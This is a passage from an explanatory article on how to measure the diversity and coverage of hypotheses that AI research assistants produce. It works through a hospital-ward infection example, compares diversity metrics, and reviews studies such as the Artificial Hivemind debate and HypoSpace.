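| 1 (the standard Vendi score) | 1.9 | 5 | Shares, weighted by Shannon entropy |
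| 2 | 1.5 | 5 | Shares, with more weight on common causes |
| Infinite | 1.25 | 5 | Only the most common cause |

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and the infinite order for detecting duplicates. A low order makes sense for a research team if one unusual hypothesis could be the valuable one, but it also gives more credit for a single irrelevant suggestion.

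No choice of order solves that last problem. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can achieve a high Vendi score, because the calculation only compares the items with one another. Ten sentences from ten unrelated books would score higher than a sensible list of causes for the ward's infections. Friedman and Dieng recommend reporting the score together with a measure of quality.

### Two sets on which the measures disagree

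In another set of ten, five hypotheses restate "nurses skip hand-washing" and five restate "patients drink contaminated water". The distance is 0 within each group and 1 between the groups. In a further set of ten, any two hypotheses are 0.4 apart, as if ten specialists had each proposed a different but related failure of hygiene.

| Measure | Two tight groups of five | Ten hypotheses, all 0.4 apart |
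|---|---|---|
| Count after removing duplicates (similarity above 0.8) | 2 | 10 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Vendi score | 2.0 | 4.2 |

The mean distance is higher for the two groups because 25 of their 45 pairs are as far apart as possible. The Vendi score is higher for the second set. It is calculated from the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix after dividing them by ten, the number of hypotheses. The second set has one eigenvalue of 0.64, which reflects what the hypotheses share, and nine of 0.04, which reflect their differences. The nine small eigenvalues raise its score to 4.2, whereas the two groups have only two non-zero eigenvalues, of 0.5 each, and score 2.

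Friedman and Dieng found the same conflict in real data when they scored samples of 2,500 molecules from several generative models. A hidden Markov model (an older statistical method for generating sequences) ranked among the most diverse by average distance but last by Vendi score. Its molecules were dissimilar on average, but the sample contained clusters of identical or nearly identical ones.

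The choice between the measures depends on what the team wants to know:

- *How many hypotheses would remain if we removed the repeats?* Use the count, and state the threshold.
- *How many causes does the list cover, allowing for how unevenly it covers them?* Use the exponential of Shannon entropy, provided that the team can agree on the categories.
- *If we picked two hypotheses to test, how different would they be on average?* Use the mean distance, or Rao's quadratic entropy if the categories have different weights.
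- *How many unrelated hypotheses would be as varied as this list?* Use the Vendi score.

Mean distance is the wrong measure to report alone in most evaluations of research assistants, because a tool can score well by repeating two contrasting ideas. Mironov and Prokhorenkova demonstrate this with 16 points in a square. Stacking four points in each corner gives a mean distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while spreading the points across the square gives 0.71. A developer who trained an assistant to maximise mean distance could end up with one that repeats a few very different ideas.

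The Vendi score has faults as well. Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements for any diversity measure on a set of fixed size. Increasing the distance between items should raise the score, replacing a distinct item with a duplicate should lower it, and a small change in the distances should change the score only slightly. None of the existing measures they examined meets all three.

The three ward hypotheses show how the second requirement can fail. If the dirty tap hypothesis is replaced with a second copy of the nurses hypothesis, the set has one fewer idea, yet its mean distance rises from 0.53 to 0.67 and its Vendi score stays at 1.9. The Vendi score doesn't change because the dirty tap's embedding is an exact blend of the other two, which would be unusual with real embeddings of hundreds of numbers. The rise in mean distance doesn't depend on this exact blend.

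The Vendi score can also fail the first requirement. In one of Mironov and Prokhorenkova's examples, three arrows lie in a plane, and moving the third further from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. The third arrow is already more than 90 degrees from the first, and the Vendi score is the same for two exactly opposite arrows as for two identical ones. Embeddings of hypotheses are rarely more than 90 degrees apart. Even hypotheses about different papers were somewhat similar on average in the experiment by Bisht and colleagues, so this fault probably matters little here.

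A newer measure meets all three requirements for points in ordinary space. Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, place a mound with a volume of 1 around each point and measure the total volume the mounds occupy, counting any overlap once. Identical points share one mound and score 1, and widely separated points score nearly 1 each. For two points at a straight-line distance r, the score is:

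1 + r / √(r² + 4σ²)

The evaluator chooses σ, which sets how far apart two items must be to count as distinct. The hypotheses about the nurses and the dirty tap are about 3.2 apart, so together they count as 1.85 hypotheses with σ = 1 and 1.30 with σ = 5. Exact repeats add no volume, so eight copies of one hypothesis score the same as a single copy. The measure therefore suits a team that wants to know how wide a range of hypotheses a list contains and doesn't mind repetition.

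### Ten hypotheses from one model or from ten

Bisht and colleagues also calculated Vendi scores for the new hypotheses that their 12 models proposed. For each paper, they compared ten hypotheses from one model with a set containing one hypothesis from each of ten models. They drew the second set 200 times per paper, choosing the models at random. For reference, they scored sets of ten hypotheses about ten different papers.

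| Effective number in a set of ten | Materials papers | Biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hypotheses from one model, same paper | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| One hypothesis from each of ten models, same paper | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Ten hypotheses about ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Using ten models instead of one increased the effective number for every paper, so the gain is real but small. On the materials papers, the 95% confidence interval is 2.8 to 3.0 for one model and 3.5 to 3.7 for ten. The extra models closed about a fifth of the gap between one model's hypotheses and hypotheses about unrelated papers on the materials papers, and about a tenth on the biology papers.

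The bottom row is a baseline for the others. Ten hypotheses about ten different papers score only 6.5 or 7.4, because scientific predictions in one field share vocabulary and form. A score of 2.9 is therefore low, but less extreme than it looks against a maximum of 10. Hypotheses about one paper also share its subject, so they can't be expected to reach 6.5.

The Vendi score and the mean similarity together can suggest whether hypotheses are evenly spread or clustered. On the materials papers, pairs of hypotheses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72. If every pair had exactly that similarity, ten hypotheses would have a Vendi score of about 3.1. If they instead formed two tight, unrelated groups with roughly the same average similarity, they would score below 2. The observed score was 2.9, close to the first case. The models seem to have written many moderately different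 versions of a common theme rather than repeating a few stock answers word for word.

Models that wrote longer hypotheses also tended to have more similar repeated runs (correlations of 0.74 on the materials papers and 0.68 on the biology papers). Length might therefore explain part of the difference between models' scores. Length was only weakly related to how similar a model's hypotheses were to those of other models, so Bisht and colleagues conclude that it doesn't account for the convergence between models.

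The researchers also ran Google's and Moonshot AI's models at low reasoning effort, and OpenAI's for the biology papers. Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models covered a wider range than ordinary chat models, so more effort might have produced more variety, but the researchers did not test this.

These results do not show whether models' hypotheses have become more varied since the 2024 study, because the methods differed. Si and colleagues showed the models their earlier hypotheses, but Bisht and colleagues did not, and they also used a different embedding program and a different measure. The count of 200 in 4,000 comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet under one set of instructions, so it would be wrong to apply it to current models.

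*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also found that language models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range than human ones. It paired the main idea of each published paper with an idea that a model generated from closely related earlier work, then sorted both sets by kind of motivation and method. Because the comparison uses these labelled categories, it does not depend on cosine similarity alone. However, the human ideas came from many research teams, so some of their variety reflects the number of people involved, and a fair comparison has to allow for that.

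### Set size and the fineness of the categories

Bisht and colleagues used exactly ten hypotheses in every set because the Vendi score depends on the size of the set. Suppose that every pair of hypotheses has a similarity of 0.6, however many there are:

| Number of hypotheses | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 12 |

The mean distance stays the same as a set grows from 5 to 100 hypotheses, but the Vendi score quadruples because each added hypothesis differs somewhat from the others. Comparing the Vendi scores of five hypotheses from one assistant and a hundred from another would therefore mostly measure the length of the lists.

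Counts and entropies over labelled causes also depend on the length of the list, but for a different reason. A short list shows less of the assistant's range. Suppose an assistant picks each hypothesis at random from 20 equally likely causes. A list of ten will contain about eight different causes on average, while a list of a hundred will usually contain all 20. Estimating how many causes remain unseen requires other methods.

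Adding a hypothesis can also lower the score. The nurses and the drinking water alone have a Vendi score of 2. Adding the dirty tap reduces it to 1.9 because the set now leans towards one side. The mean distance also drops, from 1 to 0.53, although the team still has both original hypotheses and now has another plausible one. A developer who selects assistants by Vendi score or mean distance could therefore favour one that leaves out useful hypotheses between two extremes.

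To compare lists of different lengths, an evaluator can draw many random subsets from the longer list, each the same size as the shorter list, and average their scores. This comparison is fair, but it only measures how varied the assistants would be if each had given the same number of hypotheses. If one assistant reliably offers thirty useful hypotheses and the other stops at ten, the evaluator should report that difference separately.

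The fineness of the categories can matter even more. The infection-control team might use only two categories, a real rise in infections and a change in testing. It could use the original five causes, or it could treat every specific failure as its own category, so that empty gel dispensers and untrained agency staff no longer belong together. The effective numbers from Shannon entropy would then be:

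| Categories | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| A real rise or a change in testing | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Five suspected causes | 1.9 | 5 |
| Every specific failure separately | 10 | 10 |

Tool B has a large advantage only at the middle level. With two categories, both lists look narrow, and with ten, both look as varied as possible.

Using embeddings hides this choice inside the embedding program. Friedman and Dieng note that an overly sensitive similarity measure makes every set look diverse, while an insensitive one makes every set look uniform. Rios-Sialer adds that texts can use very different words and still mean the same thing. He argues that the people affected should specify which differences matter, since no single notion of diversity suits everyone.

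One workable rule is to put two hypotheses in the same category if the same test would distinguish both from their rivals. On the ward, a stock check would reveal empty gel dispensers and the staff rota would reveal untrained agency workers, so these hypotheses belong in separate categories. "Nurses wash their hands too rarely" and "staff neglect hand hygiene" belong in the same one. The team should fix the rule before anyone sees the lists, because whoever chooses the categories afterwards can decide which tool wins.

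## What a diversity score should be compared with

An evaluator needs to compare a diversity score with a baseline, the score to expect without the effect being tested. Suppose the assistant's ten hypotheses about the ward have an average cosine similarity of 0.75. Hypotheses about one ward share a topic, a vocabulary and a format, so they would resemble one another even if each named a different cause. The assistant's list is only slightly repetitive if ten hypotheses that the team knows to be different average 0.70, but very repetitive if they average 0.30.

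The choice of baseline is central to a dispute over whether language models form an "Artificial Hivemind".

### The Artificial Hivemind study

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as requests for a story or a slogan. It gave a sample to more than 70 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, embedded their answers, and reported two kinds of repetition.

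First, when one model answered the same request many times, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

The second was between models. For each request, the researchers pooled 50 answers from each of 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar answers. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if every model wrote in its own way.

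The best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two main clusters of answers, one around "time is a river" and the other around "time is a weaver". They warned that repeated exposure to such similar text could make people think more alike. Even with min-p, a rule for choosing each next word that its developers claim makes output more varied, 81% of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues therefore concluded that the remedy had to come from changes in training.

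### Different prompts or different ideas

In September 2026, a second group of researchers published a critique, objecting mainly to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared the similarity of answers to the same request with the similarity of answers to different requests. A pair of answers to different requests might be an advertisement for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. The critics measured a median similarity of only 0.11 for such pairs, and any writer, human or machine, who keeps to the subject will score higher.

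A stricter baseline uses answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The critics looked for such pairs among answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, which came from 43 of the original models. To identify different ideas, they used a program that grouped the answers to 50 requests by their embeddings. They also had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of 100 answers to each of 15 requests, without using embeddings.

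| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | Not reported | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped by embeddings) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled from the text) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, all pairs, original study with min-p | Not reported | 81% | 61.2% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea. But the original pairs still passed that threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some repetition remained under the stricter baseline, though less than the original comparison suggested.

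The stricter baseline may be too strict. It consists of models' answers, so if all models write about a topic in the same style, the baseline rises and hides some of the repetition. The critics found that style adds almost nothing to similarity when the topics differ. Answers to different requests had a median similarity of 0.111 when they came from one model and 0.109 when they came from two. The critics could not tell whether style matters more when the topic is the same.

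No single threshold would suit every request, because the typical similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.26 to 0.90 across requests when the program grouped the answers. An evaluator who wants a threshold for hypotheses about the ward should set it by measuring how similar two such hypotheses are when specialists agree that they name different causes.

The same caution applies to Bisht and colleagues' baseline, which uses hypotheses about different papers. Two different hypotheses about the same paper are more alike than those, so the average similarity of 0.72 for repeated runs on the materials papers doesn't show how many runs repeated an idea. Their comparison between one model and several is more reliable because it kept the paper and prompt the same.

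### The metaphors about time

The critics also checked the two-cluster description by recording what each answer compared time to. Claude Fable 5 did nearly all the labelling. Of the 2,150 original answers, 90.2% used a river. The next most common metaphor was a thief, at 4.5%, and only 3.3% used weaving.

They repeated the request with 15 models, most of them newer: Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, 4.5 and 4.0, and Haiku 4.5; GPT-4.1, its Mini and Nano versions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini; and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.5 Flash. Each model gave 50 answers. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and the rest formed a long tail of 36 other metaphors, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a weaver.

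So the description of two clusters was wrong, but correcting it hardly makes the models look varied. The critics do not dispute that one metaphor dominated both sets of answers. They object to treating time as a typical topic, because it was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the labelled answers about time, compared with 23% for nature.

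Even a 90% share for the river may not be unusual, because the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time and people might choose it just as often. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of answers, but they did not ask people to write answers to the same requests. Without human answers for comparison, a high share for the river could mean either that models have lost variety or that they reproduce human habits faithfully.

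The count of eight models has the same problem. The critics calculated that if all 25 models were interchangeable, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of them. Eight is between that figure and the minimum of one, but nobody knows what 25 human writers would score.

The critics' own data suggest that models differ somewhat from one another. Rao's quadratic entropy for a pooled set is the sum of the average variety within each model and the variety between models. Across the 12 topics, the pooled score was 0.341 and the average within a model was 0.191. The remaining 0.150, or 44% of the total, came from differences between models, although some of these could be differences in style.

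The critics conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish an Artificial Hivemind, but they don't claim to have shown that models are varied. Jiang and colleagues posted a revision of their paper on 6 October 2026. Its abstract still reports a "pronounced" effect that is stronger between models than within them.

### Changing the prompt

The critics also rejected the conclusion about training. The failure of min-p, one rule for choosing words, is weak evidence about other methods, and the original study had not tested any change in training. Min-p was also a poor test case, since a reanalysis of its developers' own human evaluations found no gain in diversity.

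They then tested a simpler remedy. They wrote five alternatives to the plain request "Write a metaphor about" a topic, and fixed the wording before seeing any results. One asked for a creative metaphor, and another asked the model to avoid whatever most language models would write. The most effective told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The same 15 models gave 50 answers to every version on each of the 12 topics.

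All five versions raised measured diversity. The critics made 108 comparisons between each version and the plain request, using three measures on every topic, within models, between models and for the pooled answers. Each version scored higher in between 80% and 92% of them. The poet prompt raised the pooled Rao's quadratic entropy from 0.34 to 0.44 and the effective rank from 44 to 120. The effective rank is calculated in the same way as the Vendi score, but after subtracting the average embedding.

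Prompting made each model's answers more varied, but it increased the differences between models much less, and on Rao's measure it did not increase them consistently. If everyone in a laboratory adds "be original" to their prompts, each person might therefore get a longer list of distinct ideas, but the ideas of colleagues who use different models might still overlap almost as much as before.

### Rules for a fair comparison

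The dispute suggests six rules for anyone who evaluates a research assistant's diversity.

The most important comparison is between the tool and people given the same prompt and the same amount of time. Suppose ten infection specialists each have five minutes to write one hypothesis about the ward, and six of them write "poor hand hygiene". An assistant that gives this answer in eight of ten runs is somewhat more concentrated than the specialists, but far less concentrated than it would seem without the comparison. The number of people should also match the number of models, since ten specialists correspond more closely to ten different models than to ten runs of one model, which are like ten attempts by one person.

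Human answers are hard to collect now that people can ask a chatbot to write them. The critics ran a small trial in which online workers answered three requests. They suspected that language models had written most of the answers, so they did not use the answers as a baseline. An evaluator may need to watch people write, or use answers that predate chatbots.

The sets being compared should also be the same size. The critics used one grouping program to sort their own 750 answers about time, all from newer models, into 31 groups. When they drew samples of 750 from the original answers, using 15 models at a time, the program produced only 16 to 18 groups. It produced 42 from all 2,150 original answers, so comparing the full sets would make the older models look more varied. The equal-size comparison is still imperfect because the two requests were worded slightly differently.

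A diversity score based on embeddings should be compared with labels of the answers' content. The poet prompt almost tripled the pooled effective rank of the embeddings, but when Claude Fable 5 labelled the ideas in a sample of the answers, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Much of the gain in the embeddings may therefore have come from fresher wording. The labels did show some change in content, as the most common idea fell from 48% to 34% of the classifiable answers.

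But labels can miss rare ideas. The critics counted an idea only if at least 10 of the 100 sampled answers expressed it. The share of answers that fitted none of the counted ideas rose from 20% to around 40%, and these answers could contain new ideas that each appeared a few times or just unusual phrasing. On the ward, a cause that an assistant mentions once in a hundred runs might be the one worth testing, so a team should read the unclassified answers before discarding them.

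A fourth rule is to repeat the analysis with a second embedding program. The critics used one from OpenAI and one from Google. The new prompts increased diversity by both measures, which makes that result more credible. But the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was 0.805 with OpenAI's program and 0.831 with Google's. An evaluator who called anything above 0.82 repetitive would have called these answers repetitive with Google's program but not with OpenAI's.

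Length can also distort the scores. Bisht and colleagues found that models with longer hypotheses tended to repeat themselves more, so a prompt that only shortened the answers might appear to increase variety. In the critics' experiment, typical answer length ranged from 0.74 times the original under the poet prompt to three times under a prompt that asked for inspiration from an unexpected field. Across all topics and prompts, shorter answers were only moderately associated with larger gains in diversity (a correlation of −0.34 for the pooled answers). The poet prompt produced the shortest answers and the largest gain, but the prompt that tripled the length also increased diversity. A team comparing two assistants can avoid most of the problem by asking both for one-sentence hypotheses.

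Finally, evaluators should separate answers that list several options from those that give only one. The request was for one metaphor, but 132 of the 750 answers offered a choice of several. These came from only five of the 15 models, none of them OpenAI's. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 with these answers included, but 1.9 among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor. Similarly, in the original data, removing QwQ-32B-Preview's 50 answers from the 2,150 reduced the effective number from 7.1 to about 2, because that model often brainstormed.

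Both figures are correct. A team that wants alternatives benefits from an assistant that offers five causes when asked for one. But the difference between the figures comes from how the assistant interprets the request, and an evaluator could remove that difference by asking every assistant for the same number of hypotheses.

### A test of prompts that aim to diversify ideas

*Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) followed several of these rules when comparing ways of getting more varied ideas from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 12 tasks involved advertising slogans, very short stories and unusual uses for everyday objects. Every combination of model, task and method produced exactly 150 ideas, and fixed limits on the slogans and stories kept their lengths similar.

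The baseline prompt already asked for a response that was novel and appropriate. The simplest alternative also asked for one that would "stand out from other responses that might be generated" for the same task. This raised the mean pairwise distance by 0.04 for GPT-5.4, 0.05 for Gemini and 0.06 for Claude. Automatic quality scores also rose by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations, and the amount of text processed increased by only about a tenth.

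In a second method, planning, the model proposed five broad directions for the task and then wrote 30 ideas in each. Other methods had the model write 150 ideas and then replace each one after seeing either that idea or others from the first round. These replacement methods could produce very varied ideas, but much of their advantage disappeared once Ibrahim and colleagues counted the cost of both rounds. Planning combined with the instruction to stand out gave the best balance of diversity, quality and cost.

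The infection-control team could copy this by asking its assistant for five kinds of cause and then for two hypotheses of each kind. This would keep eight of the ten hypotheses from being about hygiene, but it would also limit the list to those five kinds. If none of them covers a change in laboratory testing, asking for more hypotheses of each kind will probably not produce that explanation.

Ibrahim and colleagues used the same model with a plainer prompt as their baseline. That is the right comparison for choosing a prompt, but it can't show whether the ideas are as varied as people's. The tasks were also creative, and a scientific question allows fewer sensible answers than a request for a slogan.

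The choice of reference set can change which model appears more original. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested 25 prompts on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast. Most of the prompts were based on established creativity techniques such as brainstorming. The researchers measured diversity as the average distance between ideas and novelty as the distance from ideas that plain prompts had produced. Qwen's ideas were less diverse than those of Gemini, GPT-4o or Grok (0.40, against 0.43 to 0.48) but more novel (0.51, against 0.43 to 0.48). The researchers also found that simple prompting strategies could make ideas more original, but that different models' ideas remained alike.

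## Coverage: whether the added hypotheses matter

Suppose Tool A adds eight absurd causes, such as the phase of the moon and the colour of the curtains, to its ten hypotheses about the ward. Its effective number of hypotheses, calculated from Shannon entropy over causes, rises from 1.9 to 7.1, above Tool B's 5, but the team has no new hypothesis worth testing. Detecting this requires an outside standard. Coverage provides one by measuring the share of the hypotheses worth considering that a set contains.

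### Variety, novelty, quality and coverage

Evaluators often treat these four properties as one:

- *Variety* is how much the hypotheses in a set differ from one another.
- *Novelty* is how far a hypothesis departs from earlier work or from what other people would propose.
- *Quality* is how good a single hypothesis is: whether it fits the known facts, whether a test could count against it, and whether the answer would be worth the cost of the test.
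- *Coverage* is how much of the worthwhile range a whole set includes.

A list of the textbook causes of ward infections could have excellent coverage and no novelty. One brilliant new hypothesis would have novelty and quality, but a team that received only that hypothesis would have poor coverage.

An experiment from October 2026 measured several of these properties separately. Kanke (2026), in *RTASTE*, gave seven recent papers on language processing to GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Spark 1.3. Each model proposed five small follow-up experiments per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team of agents. Other language model instances then ran and judged the experiments. Of the 415 proposals, the judges rated 194 sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those 194 also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would think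 of.

"New" here mostly meant that nobody had published the experiment yet. When the six models listed obvious follow-ups from the paper alone, their lists included 44% of all the proposals. On one paper, the four larger models all wrote the same experiment first, both as single agents and as teams, so those eight proposals amount to one idea.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced two thirds of the proposals that were non-obvious and went beyond the paper, but the reviewers more often recommended a larger study for the two Claude models' proposals. All the judges were language models, and two were among the six that made proposals, so these ratings may reflect preferences the models share.

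### Measures of coverage

Three measures are useful for research assistants:

- *Recall against a reference list*: someone else draws up a list of hypotheses, and the evaluator calculates the share that the tool names.
- *Hit rate at k*: the evaluator takes past questions with known answers and calculates how often the hypothesis that researchers later confirmed is among the tool's first k.
- *Presence of easily omitted kinds*: the evaluator checks for types of explanation that people and models tend to forget.

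To measure recall, suppose specialists list eight possible causes for the ward: the original five, faulty ventilation, dirty equipment and ordinary monthly variation. Tool A lists three of the eight (38%) and Tool B lists five (63%). Adding the eight absurd causes to Tool A's list leaves its recall at 38%. However, a tool could raise its recall by listing every cause it can generate, so the evaluator should also report what share of its hypotheses deserve consideration.

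Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, calculated both figures exactly, using puzzles for which a computer can list every valid answer. In one puzzle, the model learns which parts of a network respond when someone disturbs another part, and it has to propose networks of causes that would produce those responses. The researchers scored each set of N proposals in three ways:

validity = valid proposals / N

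uniqueness = distinct proposals / N

recovery = distinct valid proposals / all valid hypotheses

Recovery is recall against a complete list. On small versions of the network puzzle, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 found nearly every answer. On larger versions, every proposal from these models was still valid, but their recovery fell:

| Recovery | 160 valid networks | 125 valid block structures |
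|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 65% |
| Grok-4 | 58% | 79% |

The models had as many attempts as there were valid answers, so for each answer they missed, one attempt repeated an earlier answer. An evaluator who checked only whether the proposals were correct would have given all three models full marks.

More attempts may not help much. If a model proposes hypothesis h with probability p(h) on each independent attempt, and there are M valid hypotheses, its expected recovery after N attempts is:

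expected recovery = (1/M) × Σ (1 − (1 − p(h))^N)

A cause that an assistant mentions once in a thousand runs has about a 10% chance of appearing in a hundred. Chen and colleagues tripled three models' attempts at the hardest puzzles, which involved genetic interactions. Claude Opus 4's recovery rose by 1.8 percentage points, GPT-4o's fell by 1.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 9.9.

The hit rate at k suits a team that will test only a few hypotheses. If a tool ranks the true cause among its first three for six of ten past outbreaks, its hit rate at 3 is 60%. This measure is weak because the answers may have been in the model's training data. *Before the Action* (2026) reduces this risk by reconstructing what investigators knew before they reached a conclusion and checking for leaks. It also accepts more than one good hypothesis per question.

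A related measure counts how many of a tool's hypotheses match later research. *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism* (2026) used 50 machine-learning topics to compare a system that read papers in two-month batches with a single prompt containing all of them. The system produced 17.3 hypotheses per topic, of which 5.8% matched a later paper, or about one match per topic. The single prompt produced 13.7, of which 3.0% matched, or about 0.4 per topic. A fuller version of the system produced more novel hypotheses but covered less of the later research, so a developer may have to choose between novelty and coverage. A match shows only that other researchers pursued the idea, perhaps because the topic was popular.

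Neither of these measures reveals which types of explanation a tool leaves out. Four types are easy to forget, and each has an example on the ward:

- *No effect*: the rise is ordinary monthly variation, and nothing on the ward has changed.
- *Measurement error*: the rise comes from a change in testing.
- *Reverse causation*: infections create extra work, which leaves staff less time to wash their hands.
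- *A common cause*: a staff shortage reduces hand-washing and also leaves catheters in place too long, and the catheters cause the infections.

Tool A and Tool B each include only measurement error, so both score one out of four even though Tool B's hypotheses are more varied. The first type deserves particular attention because Bao and colleagues found that models propose fewer null hypotheses than human authors. An evaluator should drop any type that cannot apply, such as reverse causation when the suspected cause clearly came first.

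The checklist may also need to include complicated explanations. In one test on the genetic puzzles, none of Chen and colleagues' seven models found a valid hypothesis with more than three logical operations. When the researchers asked for hypotheses at each level of complexity in turn, Grok-4 found 17% of the complicated ones, but DeepSeek R1's overall recovery fell from 26% to 6%. Asking for a neglected type of hypothesis can therefore reduce coverage of other types.

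### Who draws up the reference list

If one senior consultant writes the reference list, recall measures agreement with that consultant. A tool gets no credit for a sound hypothesis the consultant overlooked, and it loses marks for leaving out one the consultant wrongly favours. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) has this problem because it treats the hypothesis that experts pursued as correct, so a model that chose a better one would score worse.

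To reduce the risk, specialists from different fields should write their lists separately, before they see any AI output. The evaluator should then keep every testable hypothesis that anyone named, because keeping only the popular ones would make the list a record of consensus.

The list should also be open to additions. Reviewers who don't know the source can examine any hypothesis that a tool named and the specialists did not. If they accept one, the ward's list grows from eight causes to nine, and Tool A's recall falls from 3/8 to 3/9. The reviewers should ask whether the hypothesis fits the known facts and whether a feasible test could distinguish it from the other hypotheses. If they ask how likely it seems, they may reject it for being unfamiliar.

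### Estimating how many hypotheses remain unseen

A team without a reference list can still estimate how much of a tool's range of hypotheses it has seen. Suppose the infection-control team asks an assistant the same question in 30 separate runs and gets one hypothesis each time. The answers contain 12 distinct hypotheses, of which six appear once, three appear twice and three appear six times each.

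Ecologists have long estimated how many species a survey missed, and one of their standard tools is the Chao1 estimator:

estimated minimum total = S + f₁² / (2f₂)

S is the number of distinct hypotheses observed, f₁ is the number seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. For the ward, the estimate is 12 + 36 / 6 = 18, so at least six hypotheses probably remain unseen.

The formula uses only the rare hypotheses because common ones carry almost no information about what a survey missed, as *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains for species. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025) give a short derivation in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*. Suppose every hypothesis appears λ times on average, and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, independent events. Then the number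 of hypotheses seen once should be λ times the number never seen, f₀, and the number seen twice should be λ/2 times the number seen once. Eliminating λ gives f₀ = f₁² / (2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers seen once and twice. On the ward λ is 1, so the number never seen equals the number seen once, which is six.

Coverage can be measured in two ways. *STADS* (2018), which applies the same statistics to software testing, divides the number discovered by the estimated total, which here gives 12 / 18 = 67%. An older formula, the Good–Turing estimate, gives the chance that the next run will repeat something already seen as 1 − f₁ / n, where n is the number of runs. Here that is 1 − 6 / 30 = 80%. A team that stops when the answers become repetitive may therefore stop too early, with an estimated third of the hypotheses still unseen.

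Chao1 depends on several assumptions:

- The runs are independent. A single list of 30 hypotheses, or a prompt that forbids repetition, would make the counts of repeats meaningless.
- The range of possible hypotheses is finite and stays the same, so the team must not change the model or the prompt between runs.
- All hypotheses are equally likely to appear. They never are, and for large samples this makes the result a lower bound. In simulations, Schmitz and Rahmann found that simple estimators often fell short when a small sample came from a population with many rare species.
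- The evaluator recognises duplicates. If two of the six hypotheses seen once merely reword common ones, the estimate falls from 18 to 10 + 16 / 6 = 12.7.

With so few observations, the estimate also depends on the formula. A version that corrects for bias in small samples replaces the second term with f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)) and gives 15.75 for the ward, so the team should treat 18 as a rough figure.

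A more serious problem is that the estimate covers only hypotheses the assistant could produce. If the model never suggests a change in testing, that hypothesis is not among the estimated 18, and more runs will not reveal it. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), which estimated the size of GPT-4's pool of ideas from its repetitions, also warns that its result describes what one technique can find, not how many ideas exist. Combining several models helps only if they miss different hypotheses.

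The assistant with the fewest distinct hypotheses can get the highest coverage estimate. One that gives the same four causes over and over has no hypotheses seen only once, so its estimated coverage is 100%. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found something similar when it asked nine models to name human diseases, checked the answers against a medical database and estimated how many more each model could name. Llama 3 70B named 1,777 diseases, an estimated 23% of the total it could name. Qwen2.5-7B named 763, and the estimate was that it could name no others, although the database contains 11,872.

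Specialists can help expose causes that an assistant misses. Suppose specialists name eight causes, the assistant names 12, and four appear on both lists. The assistant found half of the specialists' causes, so if the two lists are independent, it presumably found half of all causes, and the estimated total is 8 × 12 / 4 = 24. But people and models learn from many of the same textbooks, which makes their lists overlap more than independent lists would. The true total is therefore probably higher, and neither list can reveal a cause that both sources miss.

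### Varied ideas and performance in machine-learning competitions

A varied set of ideas should be useful if it makes success more likely. This can be tested directly on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions with objective scores. An agent earns a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants.

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 11,000 runs by agents using six models: o3, gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B, Llama 4 Maverick, Devstral and CWM. Each agent began with up to five ideas. The researchers recorded which type of machine-learning model each idea involved, such as decision trees or a neural network for images, and calculated the Shannon entropy of the types.

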